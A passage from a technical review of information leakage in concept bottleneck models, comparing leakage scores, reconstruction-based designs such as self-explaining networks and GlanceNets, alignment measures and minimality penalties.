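A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts. In the four-value example, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The true concept carries 0 bits of information about the label and the output carries 1 bit, so CTL is 1. After rounding, the output equals the true concept, so CTL is 0.

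Both scores set negative differences to zero, because a variable that carries less information than the true concept is badly learned rather than leaky. But they compare only amounts of information, so if a variable loses 0.3 bits of legitimate information about the label and gains 0.3 bits from elsewhere, its CTL is 0.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if at least one of its two scores is clearly higher and neither is clearly lower. If CTL is higher in one model and ICL in the other, they draw no conclusion.

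ICL values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers normalize the two terms differently. In the original formula, Parisini and colleagues divide the first term by the entropies of the learned variables and the second by the entropies of the true concepts. In a later version, Moreau and colleagues divide both terms by the entropies of the learned variables. Suppose two concepts are always equal, each with 1 bit of entropy, and each learned variable encodes its concept plus the same extra bit. ICL is then $2/2 - 1/1 = 0$ by the original formula and $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$ by the later one.

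### The conditional measure

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use conditional mutual information, with the true concepts as $c$:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

By this measure, the four-value code leaks 1 bit, as before, and its rounded version leaks 0 bits.

Unlike CTL, this conditional measure treats the outputs jointly. For example, the earlier animal classifier tells cats from dogs by comparing its fur and tail outputs. If the general level of both outputs varies a lot from picture to picture, neither output alone carries much information about the animal, so CTL is low. The conditional measure is still close to 1 bit, because comparing the two outputs shows whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

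Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true concepts and the outputs together. For each classifier, the average of $-\log p$ on held-out examples, where $p is the probability it gives the correct label, approximates the entropy that remains in the label given the classifier's inputs. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, so the researchers first rescale each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right.

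The estimate was tested on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. The first $b$ features determined the true concepts, and the rest fed into an extra term that affected both the concept outputs and the label. A larger $b$ leaves fewer features to leak, so the estimate should fall as $b$ rises. Each configuration used 30 values of $b$, and the configurations differed in the number of concepts, the number of examples, the noise and the type of classifier. The estimate fell as $b$ rose in nearly all configurations, though sometimes unevenly. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results.

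A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity can't be. Each classifier tends to overestimate the remaining entropy, and if the one with more inputs overfits, the difference can fall below zero. The test also checked only the direction of the estimate, not its size, so it's unclear how accurate an estimate of, say, 0.4 bits is. Makonnen and colleagues built the concept outputs by formula for this test, and their experiments with trained bottlenecks are preliminary.

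### Where the scores disagree

The following constructed cases show how far the scores can diverge. All the concepts are independent fair coins.

| Case | Surplus accuracy | CTL | ICL | Conditional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-value code, label unrelated to the concept | 50 points | 1 | n/a | 1 bit |
| Output 1 also encodes concept 2, label equals concept 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Label is 1 if exactly one concept is present, logits adjusted to reveal it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
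| Two variables with their names swapped, label is 1 if both concepts are present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, output 1 has 2 bits of entropy and output 2 has 1 bit. They share 1 bit, so ICL is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The extra information has nothing to do with the label, so a training penalty on CTL would not remove it.

The third case is the earlier example with logits of 5, 1 and −1. Each logit carries half a bit about the label, although its true concept carries none. But surplus accuracy and the conditional measure are both zero, because the true concepts already determine the label. In general, $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ can't exceed $H(y \mid c)$, so it is zero for every complete concept set, however much the variables leak. A user who reads the logit for one concept still gets hidden information about the other, and a linear label predictor depends on it. One could argue that zero is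 nevertheless correct, since the outputs contain nothing new to someone who knows all the concepts. LEAK would register this case, because a linear classifier can predict the label from the logits but not from the true values.

In the fourth case, the variable called "concept 1" tracks concept 2 and vice versa, yet all four scores are zero. ICL is zero because it compares the learned variables only with each other. OIS compares them with the true concepts, so it would be high here, which is an advantage despite the noise.

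### How well CTL and ICL predict interventions

Interventions remove leaked information, so the scores can be checked against the accuracy a model loses when it is given all the true concepts. Some of that loss may occur because the label predictor is too simple for the task, so Parisini and colleagues train a separate label predictor of the same type on the true concepts. They then measure how much less accurate the model's own label predictor is when both are given true concepts.

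Models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ widely on this test. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, two soft models with $\lambda$ values of 0.1 and 0.01 both had 100% accuracy on concepts and labels. Given the true concepts, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ had no shortfall, while the one with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell short by 67 points. CTL and ICL clearly separated the two models, but the uncertainty in OIS was too large to tell them apart.

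The group then trained soft and logit models on eight datasets and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the shortfall. The synthetic datasets come in two versions, with weakly and strongly related concepts:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
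| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL has a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets, and it is the only score whose correlation is statistically significant on all of them. ICL has a higher correlation than OIS on five datasets and a slightly lower one on the other three, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores outperform OIS on every dataset. CTL's correlation on the skin lesions is 0.49, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation there.

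Parisini and colleagues note that poor performance after interventions is a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but good performance doesn't rule it out. Performance after interventions can't be used to detect leakage in concept embedding models, because models that leak more can respond better to interventions.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

CTL and ICL measure only what is in the concept variables. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead. They built a synthetic benchmark of robot pictures in which the task is to tell apart two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. They know the true labelling rule, so they can trace each failure to its cause. In one version, the training pictures show only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the model's foot concepts cover only those six.

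Leakage was calculated for four architectures in this version, with one training run each. A probabilistic bottleneck, which represents each concept by a random variable, had the highest CTL at 0.1084, followed by the concept embedding model at 0.0982 and the ordinary bottleneck at 0.0523. An energy-based bottleneck had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000. Its concept variables barely leak because it predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image and uses the concepts only once somebody intervenes.

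Another test in the same paper catches this better. Skirzyński and colleagues intervened on each model by replacing its concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. This corrects no errors, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information that the rounded values do not carry. On the robots where they intervened, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for the energy-based model, 17.7 for the probabilistic one and 18.0 for the concept embedding model. The ordinary bottleneck lost no accuracy despite its CTL of 0.0523, because its label predictor had trained on true concepts and could not use the extra information. CTL therefore measures whether the information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it.

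The test requires no concept labels, so it is practical for models whose concepts come from a language model. With such concepts, an ordinary bottleneck lost 7.8 points whether it received its own answers or the true ones. The drop came from losing the leaked information, though it could easily be mistaken for a sign of bad concept labels.

The unseen feet also allow a rare measurement of something close to the third sense of leakage. For a robot with an unseen kind of foot, all the foot concepts are false, so you can't tell from their true values whether the foot is pointy or flat. Yet a simple classifier trained and tested on such robots recovered the foot shape from the embedding vectors with at least 99% accuracy in all four runs. A classifier trained on the original training robots was only 30% to 90% accurate. The vectors therefore contained information about feet that never appeared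 in training, but mostly in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

### Where the accuracy comes from on CUB

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, try to locate the extra information in models trained on the bird photographs. They train linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from different parts of a trained model. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on its concept probabilities. The encoding gap is how much accuracy that probe loses when the probabilities are rounded. For concept embedding models, the embedding gap is how much more accurate a probe is on the vectors than on the probabilities.

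They trained models on the usual majority-vote labels for each species and on the original annotations of each photograph. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Model and concept labels | Own accuracy | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings, species labels | 76.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 3.6 | 0.6 | n/a |
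| Concept embeddings, photograph labels | 67.5% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, photograph labels | 58.2% | 1.0 | 5.1 | n/a |

An ordinary bottleneck has no path around its concepts, so its bypass gap of 3.6 points is unexpected. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because the model's label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards. A gap of a few points may therefore be an artefact of the method. The 15.3-point gap for concept embeddings with photograph labels is much larger, and a probe on the vectors recovers all of the missing accuracy.

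With species labels, the concept outputs may leak even though the encoding gap is almost zero. After rounding, they still predict the species with 68% to 70% accuracy, while the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the original photograph annotations reached only 37.5%. They treat this figure as a rough reference and not a ceiling, because only one crowdworker annotated each photograph and the annotations contain mistakes. The difference is still large, which may be because the encoder recognises the species and then outputs that species' list of attributes. Rounding can't remove this information, because it lies in the pattern of 0s and 1s.

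Whether this counts as leakage depends on whether the species labels or the photograph annotations are treated as the true concept values. The two agree only about 82% of the time, often because the relevant part of the bird isn't visible. If the species labels are the true values, the outputs are mostly right, the concepts determine the species, and no model can have surplus accuracy. If the true values are what the annotator saw in the photograph, the surplus is about 21 points for the ordinary bottleneck trained on those annotations and about 30 points for the concept embedding model, taking 37.5% as the optimum.

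To find where in the picture the species information comes from, the same group built models that predict each concept from a small square patch. A probe on the concept outputs predicted the species with 72% accuracy when the network used the whole picture, 43% when it used patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% when it used patches 9 pixels wide. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the whole picture to 90.4% with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches, so some of the decline in the probe's accuracy reflects worse concepts rather than less leakage. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

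Small patches did not ensure that the model used evidence from the right place. With species labels, the 33-pixel model's strongest evidence was near the right part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% of the time for body concepts. For body concepts, it often used the head instead, which is a good guide to the species. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

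The group also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the concept probabilities would have seen almost no reason for the change.

### Unfaithful concepts without leakage

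A faithful concept variable carries information about its named concept and nothing else. Leakage scores measure only whether it carries anything else. A variable that outputs random noise therefore has no leakage, but it isn't faithful because it carries no information about its concept. Conversely, the four-value code matches its concept perfectly after rounding but leaks a full bit.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study the first half of the definition. They call a concept variable "faithful" if it predicts the true concept as well as possible on the data where people will use it, and they treat leakage as a separate property that can occur with or without faithfulness. They examine post-hoc models, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. The concept labels usually come from another dataset or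 from a vision-language model.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, which together determine one of 36 classes. In one experiment, the concept layer learned from abstract patterns that looked different from the objects. It identified concepts with 98% accuracy on the patterns but only 77% on the objects. A label predictor trained on the concept outputs still reached 100% accuracy, because it could adapt to whatever the outputs meant. When they replaced the predictor with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes, accuracy dropped to 21%.

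With concept labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in images from text descriptions, the learned label predictor again reached 100%, but the correct rule reached only 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The correct rule still reached 98% when a random quarter of the true concept labels were flipped. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but consistent ones, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, lead the model to learn a different concept.

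Surplus accuracy and the conditional measure would be zero in all of these experiments, because the true concepts determine the class. Replacing the learned label predictor with the correct rule exposes the problem, but that rule is rarely known outside synthetic data. A more widely usable check is to label the concepts in a sample of the pictures people will use the model on, and measure concept accuracy there.

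## The view that reconstruction makes concepts more faithful

A low label loss and a low concept loss don't rule out leakage, so supporters of reconstruction add a decoder to the model and a reconstruction term to the loss.

Suppose each picture shows a red or blue object that is square or round, and the label is 1 unless the object is both blue and round. A single variable meaning "red or square" predicts the label perfectly, but it gives three kinds of picture the same value. A decoder that receives only this variable has to output the same image for all three. Under a squared-error loss, its best output is their average, a purplish blur between a square and a circle. The reconstruction loss stays high until the encoder gives the three kinds of picture different codes.

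Reconstruction also ties the variables to the factors that produced the data. A picture has thousands of pixel values, but a few facts about colour, shape, position and lighting largely determine them, so a short code that rebuilds the pixels has to contain those facts in some form. If the designers also give the decoder unnamed variables for the background and the light, the named concepts no longer have to encode these details. This weakens the bit-counting objection that a decoder can use far more information than the true concepts hold.

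Information can be present "in some form" without each variable matching a concept. In the example, the variables "is red" and "is red or square, but not both" are enough to reconstruct all four kinds of picture, although the second is neither a colour nor a shape. Reconstruction rules out the merged variable but not this mixture. How many wrong solutions it rules out in general depends on the task.

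### Self-explaining neural networks

The idea entered concept-based models before concept bottlenecks had their present form. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wanted a model that looks like a weighted sum of concepts but has the flexibility of a deep network. An encoder $h$ computes the concepts, a second network $\theta$ computes a weight for each concept from the same picture, and the score for a class is

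$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

The model has no concept labels. Instead, they ask that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input ("fidelity"), that a few non-overlapping concepts suffice for each input ("diversity"), and that people can understand each concept immediately ("grounding"). They train $h$ as an autoencoder for fidelity and make it sparse for diversity. For grounding, they show the user the training pictures that activate each concept most. The loss is

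$$L_{\text{SENN}} = L_y\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\big\rVert + \xi\,L_h(x,\hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the pixels. The middle term would be zero if the weights were constant, so it makes the model behave like a linear one around each picture. Only the last term concerns reconstruction.

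On the MNIST digits, the model reached 99.03% accuracy, and one of its concepts seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly in sevens. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the concepts corresponded to conspicuous colours and patterns such as stripes. The model misclassified one deer as a ship, and its explanation pointed to the blue background. One would expect roughly this from a pixel-by-pixel loss, which favours large areas of colour.

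These experiments don't show what the decoder contributed, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola varied $\lambda$ but reported no model without the reconstruction term. They also set $\xi$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ and called it the sparsity strength, which leaves the weight on reconstruction unclear. They measured "faithfulness" in a different sense, testing whether a concept's weight matched the change in the prediction when they removed that concept.

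Four graduate students later rebuilt the model from scratch. One of them, omarelb, reports in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that they matched its accuracy on MNIST but struggled to find explanations that made sense, and that the sensible ones were not typical. A single concept could mix a digit's thickness with its roundness. They then replaced the autoencoder with a $\beta$-VAE, a variational autoencoder that multiplies the KL term by a factor $\beta$ to push the variables towards independence. Some variables now followed recognisable properties such as a digit's width and angle, but others still overlapped. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a student project judged by eye, but it suggests that a decoder alone was not enough and that the KL term helped.

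### Later designs with and without a decoder

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, kept the decoder and made concept labels optional. Each concept is one number, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from these numbers alone. If $\psi(x)$ stands for the concepts, $a$ for their true values, $\tilde{y}$ for the network's prediction and $s$ for a classifier that sees only the concepts, the loss is

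$$L = L_C(y,\tilde{y}) + \alpha\,L_R(x,\hat{x}) + \beta\,L_F\big(\tilde{y},\,s(\psi(x))\big) + \mu\,L_E\big(\psi(x),a\big)$$

The terms penalise wrong labels, poor reconstructions, disagreement between the network and the concept classifier, and wrong concept values. Without concept labels, $\mu$ is 0. The network's prediction $\tilde{y}$ does not pass through the concepts, so the model is not a bottleneck. The concepts provide a parallel explanation, and the concept classifier's predictions matched the network's on 95.9% of bird photographs when the model had concept labels.

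With those labels, the learned concepts lay at an average distance of 1.14 from the true bird attributes, against 1.17 for an ordinary bottleneck. Without them, the distance was 1.29, against 1.34 for a self-explaining network. These differences are small, and the distances without labels are hard to interpret because that training doesn't tie each variable to a particular attribute. Sarkar and colleagues also measure faithfulness by how well the concepts predict the label. Leaked label information would raise that score too, so the score isn't evidence that the concepts are faithful to their names.

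They did remove the decoder in one experiment, on CIFAR-10, keeping the rest of the model the same. With the decoder, the pictures that most activated each concept had an obvious property in common. They judged that this was not the case without the decoder, though label accuracy was slightly higher. This is the most direct test of the reconstruction term among the early designs, but it rests on example pictures, with no score and no independent raters. Another weakness is that the model had ten concepts for ten classes, and each concept corresponded to features of a single class, such as cats. Ten variables that simply detect the ten classes would produce equally uniform sets of pictures.

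Sometimes the decoder disappears altogether. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, combined a concept bottleneck with a self-explaining network, so that unlabelled concepts could supply what the labelled ones lack. The original self-explaining network would not run on their large images, partly because a decoder needs so many parameters. They replaced it with a discriminator $d$, a network that receives the concepts $c(x)$ together with intermediate features $h$ and judges whether both come from the same picture:

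$$L_{\text{dis}} = \big(d(c(x),h(x)) - 1\big)^2 + d\big(c(x),h(x')\big)^2$$

Here $x'$ is a different image. The model has no reconstruction loss, although surveys could easily list it as descended from a model that has one. On CUB, with 112 labelled and 144 unlabelled concepts, it misclassified 17.7% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary bottleneck. The root mean square error of the labelled concepts fell from 0.031 to 0.028.

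The discriminator still rewards concepts for carrying information about the individual picture. All birds of a species have the same true attributes, so the true values can't help match a crow's concepts to its own features rather than another crow's. The 144 unlabelled variables could hold the necessary detail, but Sawada and Nakamura apply the loss to the labelled variables too, and their accuracy figures can't show which variables hold it. The unlabelled concepts also feed the label prediction, which makes them a side channel.

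### How GlanceNets work

GlanceNets fit the strongest version of the argument most closely, because they combine a decoder with concept labels and a separate place for nuisance detail. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) built them on the variational autoencoder. The encoder produces a code $z$ with two parts. The concept variables $z_C$, such as colour and shape, feed both the decoder and a linear label predictor. The style variables, such as background texture, feed only the decoder, so unlike a side channel they can't carry information to the label predictor.

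Instead of using one standard normal prior for all pictures, GlanceNets learn a separate normal distribution $p(z \mid y)$ for each class $y$, and its mean acts as a prototype for the class. Written as a quantity to minimise, the full loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(y \mid z_C)\big] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\Omega(z_C,g)\big]$$

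The terms in the first bracket reward good reconstructions and correct labels. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the model pulls each code towards the distribution for its class, and $\gamma$ controls the influence of the concept labels $g$. The concept penalty is the usual cross-entropy,

$$\Omega(z_C,g) = -\sum_j \big[g_j \log \sigma(z_j) + (1-g_j)\log(1-\sigma(z_j))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Marconato and colleagues rescale graded concepts such as size to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is then smallest when $\sigma(z_j) = g_j$, so the variable rises steadily with the concept. Pictures without concept labels contribute to every term except this one.

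The loss does not prevent the concept variables from carrying nuisance detail. The decoder uses both the concept and style variables, so a little information about the background improves the reconstruction whether it is stored in the "size" variable or in a style variable. The style variables provide a place for this detail, but only the concept and KL terms discourage storing it in the concept variables.

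The class-conditional prior, meanwhile, changes what the KL term limits. Averaged over the data, it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y))\big] = I(X;Z \mid Y) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z \mid y))\big]$$

where $q(z \mid y)$ is the average distribution of codes within a class. With a standard normal prior, the cost is at least $I(X;Z)$. Here it is at least $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, the information that the code holds about the picture beyond the label. Once the prior has learned where each class lies, encoding the class adds nothing to the KL term. So the term can discourage the concept variables from storing the colour of the sky, but it gives no protection against excess information about the label.

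### Alignment and the DCI score

Marconato and colleagues object that earlier models pursued interpretability through sparsity, orthogonality or similar properties without defining it. They define it as alignment, in which each learned variable depends on only one human-understandable factor and rises or falls steadily with it. A variable that blends head tilt, hair colour and nose size is not aligned, because a user can't tell what a change in it means. Two variables may represent the same factor.

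To estimate alignment they use a score called DCI, developed by Eastwood and Williams to measure how well a model separates the factors behind its data. A linear regression predicts the true factors from the learned variables. The score is high if each variable matters for one factor and low if its weights spread over several. In its usual form, with $n$ factors and $r_{ji}$ for the share of variable $j$'s total weight that goes to factor $i$,

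$$\text{DCI} = \sum_j \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ji}\log_n r_{ji}\Big)$$

where $\rho_j$ is variable $j$'s share of all the weights. With two factors, a variable that puts all its weight on one of them scores 1, and a variable that divides its weight equally scores 0.

A high score doesn't rule out leakage. In the earlier code, the outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 encode both a concept and an unrelated label. With the label as the other factor, the regression gives the concept 87.5% of the weight, and the score is about 0.46. Changing the outputs to 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001 raises the score to about 0.93, although the variable still carries a full bit about the label. The score rises because the differences between outputs for the two labels are smaller, but a predictor that can detect those differences can still recover the label. The score also doesn't account for factors left out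 of the regression, such as unlabelled background detail.

Reconstruction alone can't guarantee alignment. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that no method can reliably separate the factors of variation without some supervision, and conclude that self-explaining networks can't ensure alignment either. For example, two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance might generate the pictures, and a code might record both exactly. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each variable mixes the factors equally, but the decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the picture. The reconstructions are then identical, and the rotated variables are still independent and normal, so concept labels are needed to distinguish the two codes. The claim worth considering is therefore that reconstruction improves concepts when labels already point the model towards the right ones.

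### The alignment experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested this view by comparing GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottlenecks that used the same encoder architecture, on three sets of 64 by 64 pixel images. They provided concept labels for 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training images in each set, making 15 comparisons.

| Dataset | Pictures | Task label | Length of code | Alignment advantage of GlanceNets |
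|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on black, varying in shape, size, rotation and position | Side of a random plane through the continuous factors | 7 | Up to 15 points |
| MPI3D | Objects held by a robot arm | One of 10 clusters | 21 | At least 8 points |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces with 10 yes-or-no attributes | One of 4 clusters | 10 | Almost 8 points with all labels, none with 1% or 10% |

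GlanceNets had the higher alignment score in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the two models' label accuracy was comparable in 14. The researchers averaged seven runs for CelebA. They reported test scores without error bars for the other two datasets because they found those results very stable. The comparisons are good evidence that the complete GlanceNet design improves alignment when concept labels are available.

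The GlanceNet result is much weaker evidence about reconstruction, because a GlanceNet differs from a bottleneck in several ways. It adds a decoder, a random code, a KL term with weight $\beta$ and a prior for each class. Marconato and colleagues say that the KL term encourages the model to separate the factors, and the $\beta$-VAE they build on is named for the larger weight it puts on that term. Their main results include no model that keeps the prior and the KL term but drops the decoder. That comparison would be easy to run, since the concept labels and the label predictor would still train the encoder.

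The results also fit poorly with one common reason for wanting a decoder, that it can learn from pictures without concept labels. If this were the source of the advantage, one would expect the largest gap where labels are scarcest. On CelebA, the most realistic of the three datasets, the gap was largest with full labels and absent with few. (On dSprites even 1% of the training set is almost 5,900 labelled pictures, so it says little about real scarcity.)

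The experiment doesn't seem to test the style variables either. On dSprites the code has seven entries, three for the possible shapes and one each for size, rotation and the two coordinates. On CelebA it has ten, one for each attribute, so neither code has an entry for style. The CelebA decoder had to reconstruct each face from the ten attribute variables. Since the attributes don't determine the face, one would expect reconstruction to push extra detail into the concepts. GlanceNets still scored higher with enough labels, but the DCI score covers only the ten attributes and would miss information about, say, the lighting.

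### Alignment as the transfer of names

A year later, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, gave alignment a causal foundation. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one factor in the world, such as an object's colour. The person turns a knob, watches the model's variables, and gives the variable that responds the same name as the knob. Names transfer successfully if each learned variable has the form

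$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\,N_j\big)$$

Here $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one factor that variable $j$ tracks, $N_j$ is independent noise, and $\mu_j$, on average, either always rises or always falls as that factor increases. Changing any other factor must leave $M_j$ unchanged. Separating the factors is not enough, because a variable could depend on size alone and still scramble the order of sizes, so a change in its value would not show whether an object had grown or shrunk.

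The definition also excludes leakage. Suppose "fur" and "tail" are aligned variables and an animal's species depends on some other factor that one can change independently of both. Two furry animals can then get different "fur" outputs only because of noise, and that noise has nothing to do with species. To state this generally, Marconato and colleagues consider a label $Y$ that depends only on factors $S$ outside the named concepts. They define leakage $\Lambda$ as how much better the best predictor that sees the concept variables $M$ does, in average log-likelihood, than the best predictor that sees nothing. It satisfies

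$$I(M;Y) \le \Lambda \le I(S;Y)$$

and if $M$ contains no information about $S$, then $\Lambda = 0$.

They also argue the reverse, that zero leakage implies no information about the outside factors, but this step seems to use an inequality in the wrong direction. Suppose the label depends only on an object's vertical position, and a variable named "shape" records its horizontal position. The variable doesn't help to predict the label, so $\Lambda$ is zero, but it does carry information about something other than shape. The useful implication, that aligned concepts can't leak, still holds.

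In the same framework, by Marconato and colleagues, style variables should achieve content-style separation, which requires that changes in style not affect the concept variables. The style variables may still depend on the concepts. For example, a style variable may repeat an object's colour without making the concepts any less faithful.

People sometimes group related concepts together, and the definition is looser for these groups. For example, a model might represent an object's position by its distance and angle from a corner instead of by horizontal and vertical coordinates. Each variable mixes both coordinates, but a person can still understand the pair as "position". The definition therefore allows mixing within a block of related variables, provided that a person can follow it, but forbids mixing across blocks. A block containing nose shape and sky colour would be hard for anyone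 to follow.

The framework's distinction between the factors that generated an image and the concepts in a person's head raises a problem for the reconstruction view, because the two can differ. A colour-blind observer can't distinguish some wavelengths that affect the image. Most people see that an apple is red without understanding the biological processes that make it look ripe. A doctor may need the term "intraepithelial", which means nothing to a patient looking at the same scan. A reconstruction objective favours variables that record whatever determines the pixels, which may help when people's concepts match those factors, as they do in dSprites. Otherwise, a model could reconstruct every image perfectly with variables that its users can't name, and only labels from those users would correct it.

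### Reconstructing a network's activations

Reconstruction offers a guarantee in a different setting, where researchers extract concepts from an already trained network. Here the decoder rebuilds the network's internal activations rather than the image. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the network as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ computes the activations at some layer and $g$ turns them into predictions. An encoder $E$ extracts concepts from the activations, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations from the concepts. Applying $g$ to the rebuilt activations gives new predictions, $f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))$.

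They compare three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs. The reconstruction error RE is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error FE is the distance between $f$ and $f_A$. The model completeness error MCE is the smallest error with which any function of the concepts could reproduce $f$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L_g$, then

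$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g\,\text{RE}$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $f$ and $f_A$ apply the same $g$ to activations that differ by RE on average. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding and then applying $g$ is one possible function of the concepts, so the best function's error is no larger. For example, if $L_g = 3$ and the reconstruction error is 0.2, predictions from the rebuilt activations have a root mean square error of at most 0.6.

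The bound held in every test on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with five concept extraction methods and between 5 and 50 concepts. But it was loose, mostly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affected the predictions. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Training new predictors on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the decoder was already using most of what the concepts contained.

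Kůr and colleagues extend the result to scores for how much each concept contributed to a prediction. If $g$ and $D$ are both linear apart from a constant, three common ways of computing the contributions agree, and the contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to $f_A$, so their total differs from the original prediction only by the fidelity error. With a nonlinear decoder the guarantee still holds, but the bound was two to three orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so it is nearly useless in practice.

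All of this concerns fidelity to the network and does not make the concepts faithful to their names. Kůr and colleagues say that the concepts' meaning needs separate evaluation. Mixing the concept variables in any reversible way leaves all three errors unchanged if the decoder undoes the mixing. With enough of the nonsense phrases that Wang and Paschke fed to CLIP, the reconstruction error is zero and the guarantee is as strong as possible, although the concepts mean nothing.

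## The view that extra information must be penalised directly

A concept loss and a reconstruction term both reward a concept variable for the information it contains. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, nothing penalises the variable for information it shouldn't contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the lack of such a penalty as the basic cause of leakage and adds one to the training loss.

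### Sufficient and minimal variables

The argument uses two terms from statistics. Let $z_j$ be the learned variable for concept $c_j$. The variable is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else about the picture $x$:

$$\text{sufficient: } I(Z_j;C_j) = H(C_j) \qquad\qquad \text{minimal: } I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = 0$$

Ordinary training pushes a variable towards sufficiency, because the concept loss falls as the concept becomes easier to read from the variable. It doesn't push towards minimality, since a variable that stored the whole picture would also satisfy the concept loss. The four-value code (0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1) is sufficient, because rounding recovers the concept, but it carries a full bit of extra information. Having only $k$ variables doesn't help much, because a single real number can store any amount of information. This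 is what Almudévar and colleagues mean when they say that there was never a bottleneck.

Minimality rules out leakage that some of the scores miss. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 1 and −1, the conditional measure was zero, but neither logit is minimal because each carries half a bit about the other concept. A minimal variable also has a concepts-task leakage (CTL) of zero, since it can reveal no more about the label than its concept does. It can still share information with other variables if their concepts are related, as stripes and hooked beaks may be.

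### Turning minimality into a penalty

The quantity to reduce can be written as an average over pictures and their concept labels:

$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z_j \mid x)}{p(z_j \mid c_j)}\right]$$

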